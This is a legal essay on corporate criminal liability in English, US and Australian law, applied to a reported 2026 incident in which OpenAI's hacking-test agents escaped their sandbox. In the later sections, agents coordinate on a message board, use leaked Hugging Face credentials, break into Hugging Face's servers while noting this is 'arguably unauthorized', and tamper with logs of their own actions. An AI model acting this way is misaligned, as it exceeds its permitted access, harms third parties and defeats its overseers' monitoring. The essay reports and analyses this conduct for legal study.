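English courts have traditionally been less willing than American ones to convict a company for an employee's crime. Under the identification doctrine, a company has a guilty mind only if someone senior enough to count as the company had one. Parliament relaxed this rule for economic crimes in 2023 and for all other crimes in June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face break-in, but a human must still have had the guilty mind.

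### A shipwreck and a box of washing powder

The doctrine began in a civil case. A ship belonging to Lennard's Carrying Company ran aground after its badly maintained engines failed, and the cargo was lost. By statute, a shipowner did not have to pay for a loss that happened without its "actual fault or privity". According to a lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018), Viscount Haldane reasoned in the House of Lords in 1915 that a company has no mind, so a court must look for the person who is its "directing mind and will". In this case that person was Mr Lennard, who managed the ship, and his fault was the company's fault.

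Three decisions in 1944 brought the idea into criminal law. In *Kent and Sussex Contractors*, the court held the company responsible for its transport manager, who had used false records to get petrol coupons. In *ICR Haulage*, a company could be guilty of conspiracy because its managing director was. In *Moore v Bresler*, a company was guilty over false tax returns even though the officials responsible for them had been cheating the company. None of these cases settled how senior the person had to be.

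The leading case on that point began one day in September 1969, when a Tesco store in Northwich had a poster in its window offering Radiant washing powder for 2s. 11d. instead of 3s. 11d. The reduced-price packs had run out the evening before, and an assistant had filled the shelf with ordinary ones without telling the manager, Mr Clement. Clement did not check the shelf but wrote "All special offers O.K." in the store's record book. A pensioner who had to pay full price complained, and magistrates fined Tesco £25.

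The offence did not require a guilty mind. But the Trade Descriptions Act 1968 gave Tesco a defence if it could prove that the offence was due to "another person" and that Tesco had taken all reasonable precautions. The prosecution argued that Clement was "king" of his shop, so his carelessness was Tesco's own.

The House of Lords rejected this in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass*, decided in 1971 but usually dated to 1972, when it appeared in the law reports. Lord Reid distinguished people who act *for* a company from those who act *as* the company. The second group normally consists of the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers, plus anyone to whom the board has given full discretion over part of its work. Clement was three levels below the board, under a branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director. Lord Morris called him "a cog in the machine".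 He was therefore "another person", and Tesco, which had trained and supervised him properly, was not guilty.

The prosecution had warned that a chain store in Piccadilly would owe its customers less care than a village shop. Lord Reid replied that Clement was equivalent to the village shopkeeper and could be prosecuted. But a careless shopkeeper risks a fine on his own business, while Tesco risked nothing from Clement's carelessness. Hansard (1971) records that six weeks later an MP, Mr Fletcher-Cooke, complained that nobody had expected the 1968 Act to let a large business escape by blaming a manager. The government saw no need to change the law.

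### Why large firms do better

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge, in Belgium, with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and 193 people died. The assistant boatswain, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep. The official inquiry also blamed the people who ran the company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'*, the company knew of five earlier occasions when ferries had sailed with their doors open. When crew asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, the managers replied, "Nice, but don't we pay someone to do this?"

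Prosecutors charged P&O European Ferries and seven individuals with manslaughter. The company argued that only a human being can commit manslaughter. Mr Justice Turner disagreed, and Douglas, in *Master or Servant*, describes the case as accepting that a company can be guilty of the crime. But the trial collapsed after 27 days, according to The Independent's *When tragedy strikes, who is to blame?*. The Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in '87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* reports that the judge found too little evidence against the company and five of the individuals, and that the prosecution dropped its case against the other two.

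To convict P&O, the prosecution had to prove that a senior person was personally guilty of manslaughter. Smaller faults by several people were not enough. Another judge applied the same rule in LCCSA's *R v Great Western Trains Co* (1999), about the Southall rail crash that killed seven people, and the Court of Appeal agreed with him the following year.

A senior person's guilt is much easier to prove in a small firm. Four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993. Peter Kite owned the activity centre and was directly in charge of it. Godalming College's *History of corporate manslaughter* explains that he went to prison and his company, OLL Limited, was fined £60,000. Nobody doubted that Kite was the company's directing mind, and he was close enough to the danger to be guilty himself, whereas P&O's directors were far removed from the work of closing the ferry's bow doors.

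Barclays later benefited from the doctrine in a different way, because even its most senior executives were not senior enough for their state of mind to count as the bank's. During the 2008 banking crisis, the bank raised money from Qatari investors to avoid a government bailout. It told the market that the investors would get a commission of 1.5% in the first round. The prosecution alleged, as set out in the High Court's *The Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor* (2018), that the investors had demanded 3.25% and that Barclays secretly paid the difference by buying £42 million of "advisory services" it did not really want. A second agreement, for £280 million, followed a few months later.

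The Serious Fraud Office's *Barclays PLC and Barclays Bank PLC* dates the first charges, against the parent company and four individuals, to June 2017. The executives denied any dishonesty, and the courts eventually acquitted everyone who stood trial. Mr Justice Jay dismissed the case against the bank before trial in May 2018, even assuming that the prosecution could prove its allegations. According to Chambers' *Corporate criminal liability and the Barclays judgements*, he reasoned that the executives could negotiate the deals, but only the board or one of two committees could commit the bank to them. The chief executive and the finance director were therefore not its directing mind for this purpose. The High Court refused to revive the charges.

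### Lord Hoffmann's alternative

A more flexible approach had been available since the Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand. Two employees of Meridian, a Hong Kong investment company, improperly used money Meridian managed to help buy 49% of a New Zealand company. New Zealand law required an investor to give notice when it knew that it had a substantial holding in a listed company. Meridian gave no notice, because its board and managing director did not know what the two men had done.

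Lord Hoffmann held that Meridian knew because its chief investment officer, Mr Koo, knew, whether or not Koo was the company's directing mind. He explained that a company's constitution and the general law of agency usually settle whose acts count as the company's. If those rules would defeat a statute's purpose, the court should ask whose act or knowledge the statute was meant to treat as the company's. The notice rule was meant to tell the market quickly who was buying, and it would do this badly if a company "knew" about a purchase only once its board had found out.

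Suppose an investment fund's AI agent buys the shares and no human notices. Lord Hoffmann's reasoning supports a respectable argument that the fund knows what is in its agent's records, since the market needs the information just as much. But his rules attribute the acts of "natural persons" to a company, and a court would have to go further than he did to include software. The argument is also weaker for hacking, because a law against deliberate break-ins can still serve its purpose without covering break-ins that nobody intended.

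English criminal courts have made little use of *Meridian*. In *St Regis Paper* (2011), a technical manager at one of the company's mills had falsified pollution records, and the Court of Appeal refused to treat his intention as the company's.

### The senior manager test

Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 makes an organisation guilty if a senior manager commits a listed economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (Horder, 2025) describes the Act as Parliament's first significant change to the judge-made rules on corporate guilt.

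A senior manager, whatever their job title, is "an individual who plays a significant role" in deciding how the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities are to be managed or organised, or in actually managing or organising them.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extended this test to every criminal offence. It became law on 29 April 2026, and section 250, which contains the extended test, replaced section 196 on 29 June. Section 250 covers an offence committed entirely abroad only if the organisation would have been guilty had it done the same thing itself, so an English court might not have been able to try OpenAI over the July attack.

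Under the government's explanatory notes, which the law firm Travers Smith discusses, the manager need not have had authority to commit a crime. It is enough that the act was of a kind she had authority to do. New Law Journal points out that a company cannot defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the offence. The boundaries of the definition are uncertain because no publicised case had used the 2023 version when Clifford Chance's *Major changes to corporate criminal liability in the UK* (2026) came out in February.

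A case like the one against Barclays would probably go to trial today, because a chief executive is plainly a senior manager and negotiating with investors is part of the job. Clement would still not count as a senior manager, since one store is not a substantial part of a chain with hundreds. The Zeebrugge prosecution would still have failed, because the new test requires one senior manager to have committed the whole offence, and the prosecutors could not prove that anyone senior had.

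### Three versions of the same break-in

Suppose a company in London tests hacking agents much as OpenAI did, and the agents break into another firm's servers. The basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act requires that someone intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised.

If the company's head of research told the agents to break in, she is guilty and so is the company. A court would treat the agents as her tools. The company's best argument would be that she acted outside her authority, for instance by using the agents to read a former partner's messages.

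Now suppose that she only approved the test, with the usual safeguards off, knowing that the agents might get out and attack someone. She took a risk but did not intend the break-in, so neither she nor the company has committed the basic offence. Evidence from earlier tests could change this, because an English jury may infer that a person intended a result if she knew it was virtually certain. Her hope that this run would be different would hardly matter if the agents had attacked an outside company in every previous run, but if they had done so in one run out of fifty, she was reckless at most.

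For some other crimes, recklessness is enough. The Criminal Damage Act 1971 covers reckless damage to physical property. A senior manager who let an agent run a factory's machinery, knowing that it might well wreck the building next door, could be guilty if it did, and section 250 would make the company guilty too. Good safeguards would help the company only by suggesting that she had not been reckless. So whether approving a dangerous use of an agent makes the company guilty of a crime depends largely on whether the agent damages physical property or hacks into a computer.

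In the third version, nobody senior knew anything. The company is not guilty of any offence that requires a guilty mind, even if a junior engineer watched the break-in and deliberately helped it. An English court could not easily combine what the engineer knew with his boss's decision to run the test. The OpenAI case is close to this version, because one team saw early warnings that senior people did not connect. The rule also gives companies a reason to keep senior people uninformed.

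The result could be different for offences like Tesco's, which do not require a guilty mind. If an AI agent had been in charge of the shelves and the poster at Northwich, Tesco could not have blamed "another person", because an agent is not a person. It would have had to argue that the mispricing was due to a mistake, an accident or "some other cause beyond his control", which the 1968 Act also allowed. A court might well have answered that a company controls its own software, in which case Tesco could have been worse off with a careless agent than with a careless manager.

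### Could the agent be the senior manager?

A company might put an AI agent in charge of a whole division, where it sets prices, chooses suppliers and assigns work to staff. The agent would then do the work that section 250 describes, but it would probably not count as a senior manager, because the section defines one as "an individual", which in British statutes ordinarily means a human being. The manager must also commit an offence, which an AI cannot do because it is a thing. Slabe writes that an AI is not an employee, "much less a senior manager".

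The older doctrine leads to the same result. An agent allowed to run a division as it sees fit matches Lord Reid's description of a delegate with full discretion much better than Clement did. But Lord Reid also said that a company "must act through living persons".

A company that replaces a divisional head with an agent therefore has one fewer person whose guilty mind could be attributed to it. It will usually still have other senior managers. Whoever decided to put the agent in charge is one of them, because that decision concerns how a substantial part of the business is organised, but that person may have had no criminal purpose. This gap in liability would be widest in one of the AI-run companies that Arbel and colleagues propose. If the owners stayed out of its management, it might have no senior managers at all, and so be unable to commit most serious crimes.

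Changing "individual" to "individual or AI system" would not close the gap, because a court would still need some way to decide whether the system had committed an offence, and would again face the problem of determining its state of mind.

### The programmer's mind

One way round that problem is to look at an earlier moment, when a human was still making the decisions. Singapore's Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute that IMDA discusses in its paper on AI agents. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. It failed to update some security credentials, so its system could no longer get prices from outside markets. A trading program owned by another company, B2C2, then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate.

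Quoine wanted to undo the trades under a rule that lets a party escape a contract it made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake. But computers had made these contracts with no human involved. The majority decided that the relevant state of mind was that of B2C2's programmer when he wrote the program. He had not known of any mistake, so the trades stood.

This makes sense for a program that follows fixed rules. Given the same prices, it always makes the same trade, so the programmer has in effect decided in advance what it will do. An AI agent can choose a step that its makers never considered, as the July agents seem to have done, so the makers would have neither known about the step nor intended it. IMDA warns that a company could use this to disclaim responsibility for anything unexpected its agent did.

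It is also unclear whether the model's developer or Company Y would count as the programmer of Alice's booking assistant. A court could instead ask whether either of them knew that such agents sometimes break rules when a task is blocked, much as courts ask whether an animal's keeper knew of its dangerous tendencies. Such knowledge might prove recklessness, but not that anyone intended the hack.

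Lord Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, paid less attention to the programmer. He asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have had to conclude that the trades resulted from a gross error. This test works just as well for an AI agent, because it does not depend on what anyone was thinking at the time. Any reasonable person who had watched Alice's assistant enter Z's servers would have known that Z had not allowed it.

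IMDA is concerned that, under Lord Mance's test, businesses could not be sure their trades would stand, because that would depend on what a judge considered commercially reasonable. A more basic objection in a criminal case is that the test could show that a reasonable person would have known the access was unauthorised, but the Computer Misuse Act requires proof that the defendant knew.

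## Can pieces of knowledge held by different people be added together?

An English court cannot easily convict a company by combining one employee's knowledge that a test is going wrong with another's decision to continue it. Some American judges have been more willing to do so. The doctrine of aggregation, or collective knowledge, treats a company as knowing everything its employees separately learned in their work. This could matter for the July break-in because several groups at OpenAI each saw part of what was happening.

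### The bank and the bookmaker

The best-known case supporting aggregation is *United States of America v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. James McDonough regularly withdrew large amounts of cash from one of the bank's branches. Time's *My, What a Friendly Customer* describes him as a convicted loan shark and bookmaker. According to the authorities, he gave a head teller $100 in an envelope four times, and one Christmas he brought so much wine that employees handed it out from a cart.

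Banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, McDonough handed a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena. Its failure to report them was a felony if the failure was wilful and part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in a year.

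The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew about the reporting duty if any one employee knew about it, or if several employees each understood only part of the rule but together understood all of it. The bank objected that the jury could then convict it merely for poor internal communication. The First Circuit approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability just because no single person had all of it.

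To convict the bank, the prosecution had to prove both knowledge and an intent to disobey the law. The judge allowed the jury to find that intent if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duty.

There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff suspected he was a bookmaker splitting his cheques to avoid the rule. In August 1984 investigators told the branch that the withdrawals were reportable, but the bank waited nine months to report them.

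If Murphy knew both the rule and the facts, as the teller said, the jury did not have to add anyone's knowledge to hers. The case therefore supports aggregation less strongly than people often claim, and it does not show that a company can commit such a crime through the combined knowledge of innocent employees.

The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough, Murphy and another head teller. Nobody can be sure how the jurors concluded that the bank acted wilfully, though the acquittals suggest that its indifference mattered. The maximum fine was $500,000 per count, but the actual fine was far lower. The bank also paid the Treasury a civil penalty of $31,000 (Zagaris, 1988, *Bank of New England Fined for Violations of Bank Secrecy Act*).

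### A contractor with two sets of clients

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to aggregate different people's knowledge in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The company was advising the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials. It had promised to avoid conflicts of interest, but it was also working for companies in that business. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for public money pay triple damages. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth.

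The trial judge told the jury to treat everything SAIC's employees knew as "one collective pool of information", and the government won about $6.5 million. The D.C. Circuit set aside almost all of that and ordered a new trial. The instruction allowed the jury to find that SAIC knew its claims were false even if nobody there knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court called this "essentially negligence or mistake by another name".

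The court distinguished the Bank of New England case because the guilty intent there had come from specific employees. That slightly oversimplifies the case, since the jury could also convict because of the bank's indifference as an organisation. The court's other reason is more convincing. If a company's structure prevents it from learning that its claims are false, the government can already try to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. Adding up what employees knew would also make companies liable when their staff had honestly failed to communicate.

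### Shareholders and a bungalow

In *Southland Securities v INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), investors accused a software company of misleading them about its products and earnings. They had to show an intent to deceive or severe recklessness. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, looked for that state of mind in the officials who had made or approved the statements or supplied information for them. It refused to rely on what all the company's officers and employees collectively knew.

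This leaves a possible loophole. A chief executive might discover that a press release is false and keep quiet because he wants investors to believe it. If he did not write, approve or contribute to it, the company might escape liability.

The English Court of Appeal reached a similar position in *Armstrong and Another v. Strain and Others* (1952). A couple bought a bungalow from a man called Strain for £2,400. His estate agent, Skinner, had told them that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. This was untrue because the bungalow had already subsided four times. It soon began to crack again. Strain knew the bungalow's history but did not know what Skinner was telling buyers, and Skinner did not know that his claim was false.

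The couple argued that the law treats a principal and his agent as one person, so Strain's knowledge and Skinner's statement together amounted to fraud. The court replied that there is "no way of combining an innocent principal and agent" to produce dishonesty.

The result would have been different if Strain had deliberately kept Skinner ignorant in the hope that Skinner would mislead a buyer. The trial judge, Mr Justice Devlin, had written an article as a barrister distinguishing this "fraudulent division" of knowledge from an "innocent division". He cleared Strain of fraud only "with reservations".

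The High Court took the same approach to a company in *Veranova v Johnson Matthey* (2026), described in Macfarlanes' *Corporate dishonesty*. The buyer of a health business said the seller had fraudulently promised that no important contract was under renegotiation. The court would not combine one executive's knowledge of the facts with another's knowledge of the promise; at least one person had to be dishonest. The judge accepted that there was no clear authority on the point and gave permission to appeal.

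In *Synthos v Ineos*, decided the same year, a court did combine several people's knowledge, partly because the contract said that certain individuals' knowledge would count as the company's. Companies can therefore agree in advance that knowledge will be combined, but a stranger like Z has no contract that could include such a term.

### Adding facts and adding intentions

Most of these decisions depend on the difference between knowing facts and having a guilty intention. One bank employee may know that a customer withdrew $12,000, and another may know that the bank must report withdrawals of that size. Together they have all the information the bank needs, and it is fair to expect the bank to combine it. But if neither employee intends to break the law, combining their knowledge cannot create that intention. The Fifth Circuit quotes a New York court as saying that a company may have the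 collective knowledge of its employees, but has a guilty state of mind only if one of them does.

The line is harder to draw when knowledge itself makes the conduct wrong. Under the False Claims Act, the government does not have to prove that anyone intended to cheat, only that the company knew its claim was false. Adding up what different people knew would then be enough to prove the entire guilty mind. Aggregation is easier to justify where the prosecution must also prove a further fault, such as the wilfulness in the Boston case.

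### Who at OpenAI knew what

The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 includes a chronology, though it does not name the people involved.

| Date in 2026 | Who was involved | What they saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to |
| 27 June | On-call staff | Followed up a security alert, traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop |
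| 5 July | Incident responders | Found that someone or something had taken control of an internal software service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI (no team given) | Resumed its hacking tests after blocking the known weaknesses |
| 17 July | OpenAI (no team given) | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether a break-in it had just announced affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Security staff | Received another alert and began stopping ExploitGym runs |
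| 20 July | Security staff | Connected their own agents to the Hugging Face break-in |

The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI has not explained why that information did not reach them. In August, it said it was still reviewing its response.

The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes an OpenAI summary that used "should have" instead, which comes close to admitting carelessness.

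More may emerge in court. According to Smalley, California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

### What did OpenAI know?

There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI realised before 20 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. So even if a court adds together everything its staff knew, the company did not know about the break-in while it was happening. Combining their knowledge could only affect what OpenAI is taken to have known about the risk.

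A court that looked at employees one by one would find that each group knew something worrying but incomplete. The team in May knew that agents had reached the internet. The on-call staff in June knew that agents in a hacking test were communicating and probing the internal network. The responders in July knew that something had seized control of an internal service.

Added together, these facts meant that by 7 July OpenAI knew its agents could get online, cooperate and take over systems without permission. This is close to knowing that they might attack an outsider. OpenAI could reply that it had blocked the known weaknesses and that the agents escaped through one nobody knew about. But the agents had already found a previously unknown weakness in June, which weakens this reply.

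Proving negligence does not require adding together what different employees knew. A court would ask what a reasonable company would have known and done, and a reasonable company passes such warnings on to the people who decide whether to continue a test. Even the D.C. Circuit, which is sceptical of aggregation, accepts that a company is liable for its employees' negligent acts. The employees' combined knowledge would still be useful evidence that an attack on someone was foreseeable.

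Recklessness is harder to prove, because it requires that someone was aware of the risk. The on-call staff who let the June test continue may have thought they were dealing with a misbehaving program on an internal network. The case could be stronger against whoever restarted the tests on 7 July, but only if that person knew about the earlier warnings, and nothing published shows this.

If employees' knowledge can be added together, a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI knew everything its staff knew when it restarted the tests. The First Circuit's reasoning leaves some room for that argument, but the D.C. Circuit and the English courts would probably reject it. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, the prosecutor could argue instead that OpenAI's structure kept the warnings from its leaders. But the False Claims Act defines recklessness more broadly than most criminal law does, and even under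 that Act an honest failure to communicate is not enough.

The Bank of New England's "flagrant indifference" included doing nothing for nine months after investigators told it about the problem. OpenAI, by contrast, shut down the affected service the day it discovered the damage and told the maker about the weakness the next day. The decision of 27 June looks worse, but one bad judgment by on-call staff is probably not flagrant indifference.

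Combining what different people know does not establish intention under any version of the rule. Many people may each know of something that makes a break-in more likely without any of them wanting one. Aggregation would therefore not help a prosecutor prove the intentional access that American hacking law requires.

### Do unread logs count?

OpenAI's records contained a more specific warning than anything its staff are known to have seen. On 13 May an agent searching for a file used a Hugging Face user's login credential, which had been exposed online. On 26 May other agents used six such credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI reconstructed these events later and says it has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July break-in. But if unread records count as a company's knowledge, OpenAI knew more than six weeks before the attack that its agents were using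 other people's Hugging Face accounts.

The First Circuit's rule adds up only what employees know, so it does not go that far. *Armstrong v Strain*, a summary of Devlin's trial judgment, quotes his distinction between a man who was once told a fact and has "pigeon-holed it somewhere in his brain" and a man who is fully conscious of it. Devlin held that fraud requires the second kind of knowledge. An unread log is not even the first kind, because nobody has told the company's staff what is in it.

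Counting every log as knowledge would also make companies responsible for knowing far too much. METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts, mostly covering a single week, and OpenAI's review covered millions of runs. OpenAI had also improved its monitoring software after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the same search in May might have found much less. Logs can also be unreliable. Forlini reports that the agents put a lot of effort into tampering with the records of their own actions.

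But a company should not benefit from refusing to look. In a negligence case, a court can ask what reasonable monitoring would have shown. Where the law requires actual knowledge, an unread log should count only if the company was wilfully blind. An unopened automatic alert deserves more weight than an unread log, because the company built the system to bring that kind of problem to its attention.

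### Can an agent's knowledge be added to its company's?

According to OpenAI, one agent wrote in July that it was attacking "third-party HF" and that this was "arguably unauthorized". A prosecutor might want to combine that statement with what the staff knew about the earlier escapes. But the First Circuit's rule covers employees, and an AI agent is not an employee.

Even if a court treated such an agent as an employee, it might not need to combine knowledge held by different people. An agent that recognised an attack as unauthorised and then took part would itself have had the knowledge and made the choice, much as Murphy allegedly did at the bank. The difficulty would be deciding whether the agent's written reasoning is evidence of a mind at all, and combining knowledge does not help with that.

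Combining knowledge would matter more where agents had divided up the work. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials online and posted them on the message board for others to use. An agent that took one from the board might have had no record of where it came from. Taken together, the agents' records would show that the credentials belonged to strangers. A court could reasonably use such records to establish what information OpenAI had, but not what it intended.

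The argument for combining records is strongest when the law requires a company to report something. If one of a bank's AI systems handles a $12,000 withdrawal and another contains the reporting rules, it would be odd if the bank could plead ignorance because it had replaced its tellers with software. But a prosecutor would still have to prove that the bank's failure to report was wilful, and the two systems' failure to exchange data would not prove that.

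Combining human and machine knowledge is most clearly dangerous in fraud, because a company could be found fraudulent when nobody in it was dishonest. A salesman at Company Y might honestly tell customers that its assistant never breaks into other people's computers, while unread logs record that it has. On the reasoning in *Armstrong*, an English court should refuse to find fraud unless someone at Y had deliberately kept the salesman ignorant, though Y could still be liable for carelessness.

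### Does one lab's incident give notice to the others?

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and said its lessons apply to the whole AI industry. Anthropic and Meta made their own disclosures within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

Under aggregation, what OpenAI's employees knew does not count as another company's knowledge. But once an incident is public, a court can expect other developers to learn from it. OpenAI's detailed account says that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the incident, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. A developer that now gives hacking agents apparently impossible tasks, plenty of time and little supervision would struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable.

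The warning is weaker for another developer, whose model may not behave the same way, and for a small firm that rents a model and may have no reason to study a 37-page technical report. But by now even that firm should know that agents sometimes break rules to finish a task.

Other developers also depend on what the first one decides to publish. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that European law requires developers to tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models. That duty applies only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage.

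To prove recklessness at a second lab, a prosecutor would usually need to show that someone there was aware of the danger. A safety researcher might have read OpenAI's report closely while the manager who approved a similar test had not. Unless the researcher had warned the manager, the prosecutor would again have one employee who knew about the danger of the test and another who approved it.

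## Can a company be blamed for how it was run?

When one employee knows that a test is dangerous and another, unaware of the danger, approves it, a prosecutor may find no guilty person, even though a well-run company would have made sure the two talked. Australia and the United Kingdom have passed laws that let courts judge the organisation instead. Some of these laws still require that a person in the company committed a crime, so they don't cover most of the harm that AI agents do on their own.

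### Corporate culture in Australia

Section 12.3 of Australia's Criminal Code covers federal crimes that require intention, knowledge or recklessness. A company has the necessary guilty mind if it authorised or permitted the offence, even tacitly. The prosecution can prove this by showing any of the following:

1. The board acted with the guilty mind itself, or authorised or permitted the offence.
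2. A senior manager whose conduct represents the company's policy did so. The company can escape liability here by proving that it took due care to prevent it.
3. The company had a culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence.
4. The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey the law.

The last two go well beyond the identification doctrine. "Culture" includes any attitude, policy, rule or practice in the relevant part of the company, so a prosecutor could rely on the habits of a single testing team.

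It is much less clear whether a bad culture is enough when no human had a guilty mind. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, an official guide for lawyers, argues that it is not. In its example, a construction company has poor safety habits, and its crane driver ignores the rules and kills a rigger. The company could be guilty of manslaughter through negligence. But if its culture could also count as intention, nothing would separate corporate manslaughter from corporate murder, so under the guide's approach intention depends on the driver's state of mind. The law professor Eric Colvin disagrees and thinks a company's culture can contain a fault that no individual had.

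This dispute matters greatly for AI agents because, on the guide's reading, a company whose culture encouraged its agents to hack would not be guilty of intentional hacking unless some human had intended it. The guide's objection is strong for companies that merely failed to build a good culture, but weaker for a company whose policy *directed* the conduct, because directing conduct is much closer to intending it. In 2020 the Australian Law Reform Commission suggested, as one of two options, making clear that no individual need have committed the complete offence. It would also have dropped the fourth route, since prosecutors should not have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a culture did not exist.

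No court is known to have convicted a company under the culture provisions in more than twenty years. One case reached trial, but the judge ended it before the jury could decide, partly because the offence charged required dishonesty, which the section does not mention.

The Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence* sets out a neighbouring rule that may be more useful. For crimes that require only negligence, a court can add together the conduct of any number of employees and judge the company's conduct "as a whole". Evidence can include poor supervision or a failure to get information to the people who need it. That fits OpenAI, where news of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders who needed it. Because the rule adds up conduct instead of knowledge, a court does not have to invent an intention that nobody had. But few serious crimes rest on negligence, and the main hacking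 offences do not.

### Corporate manslaughter

After the prosecutions over the Zeebrugge and Southall disasters failed, the UK Parliament passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. An organisation is guilty if four things are true:

1. It owed the person who died a duty of care of a kind listed in the Act.
2. The way it managed or organised its activities caused the death.
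3. This was a gross breach of the duty, falling far below what anyone could reasonably expect of it.
4. The way its senior managers ran those activities was a substantial element in the breach.

No individual has to be guilty of an offence. Jurors must consider whether the organisation broke health and safety law, and they may consider whether its attitudes, policies and accepted practices encouraged the breach.

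This approach works well for AI agents. Suppose a hospital's managers let an agent set patients' drug doses, although tests have shown that it sometimes skips the allergy check to finish sooner, and a patient dies. The prosecutor can ignore what the agent "thought" and focus on how the managers ran the hospital. But if a junior team had hidden the test results from careful managers, the hospital would probably not be guilty, because the fourth condition would not be met.

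The Act has led to a few dozen convictions, mostly of small and medium-sized companies. The first company convicted, in 2011, was Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, which had eight employees. A young geologist had died when the pit he was working in collapsed, and the judge fined the company £385,000. Prosecutors could often convict companies of that size under the old law too, as they did in the Lyme Bay case. The Act has had less effect on the large companies that prompted it, and it doesn't cover victims like Hugging Face, because it applies only when someone dies.

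### Failing to prevent bribery and fraud

Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a commercial organisation is guilty if someone associated with it, such as an employee, agent or subsidiary, pays a bribe to win it business or a business advantage. It is guilty even if its senior managers did not know about the bribe. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

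Section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 does much the same for fraud, but only for large organisations, broadly those that meet at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and assets above £18 million. The associated person must have meant to benefit the organisation or its clients. The organisation has a defence if it proves that its precautions were reasonable, or that it was reasonable to have none.

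Courts have convicted only a handful of companies of failing to prevent bribery. Sweett Group, Petrofac and Glencore's British subsidiary all pleaded guilty. Others, including Rolls-Royce and Airbus, avoided trial by agreeing with prosecutors to pay large penalties and make reforms. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 staff, was unusual in fighting its case. It argued that a firm of its size did not need elaborate procedures, but a jury convicted it in 2018. The fraud offence applies only to frauds committed since 1 September 2025, and there was no known conviction as of early December 2026.

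These offences would cover less of the harm done by AI agents than their names suggest. They apply only when somebody has committed bribery or fraud, which an AI agent cannot legally do. If a hospital's billing agent starts inflating claims by itself, the hospital has not legally failed to prevent a fraud. A company that replaces a dishonest sales team with an equally deceptive agent could therefore reduce its risk of prosecution without reducing the harm.

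### Finding an intention in a system

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argues in *Catching the corporate conscience* (2022) that a company shows its state of mind in its systems, policies and practices. Under this theory, which she calls "systems intentionality", a court can study how a system works and what it is for, without having to find an employee who wanted the result.

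The theory received support in the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Captain Cook College sold online diplomas. The government paid the fees directly to the College, and students still enrolled about two weeks into a unit owed the government the fees plus a 20% charge. Recruiters earned commission for each student who stayed enrolled past that date. The College knew that some recruiters were signing up people who did not understand the debt or could not do the course.

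The College had two safeguards. Its staff phoned applicants a couple of days later, when the recruiter was not with them, and it withdrew students who took no part and could not be reached. Recruiters complained and enrolments fell, so in September 2015 the College dropped both. Its monthly income from the scheme rose from about $326,000 in August to $18.9 million in December. Of the students who enrolled in this period and passed the first deadline, 86.5% never logged in to the learning system.

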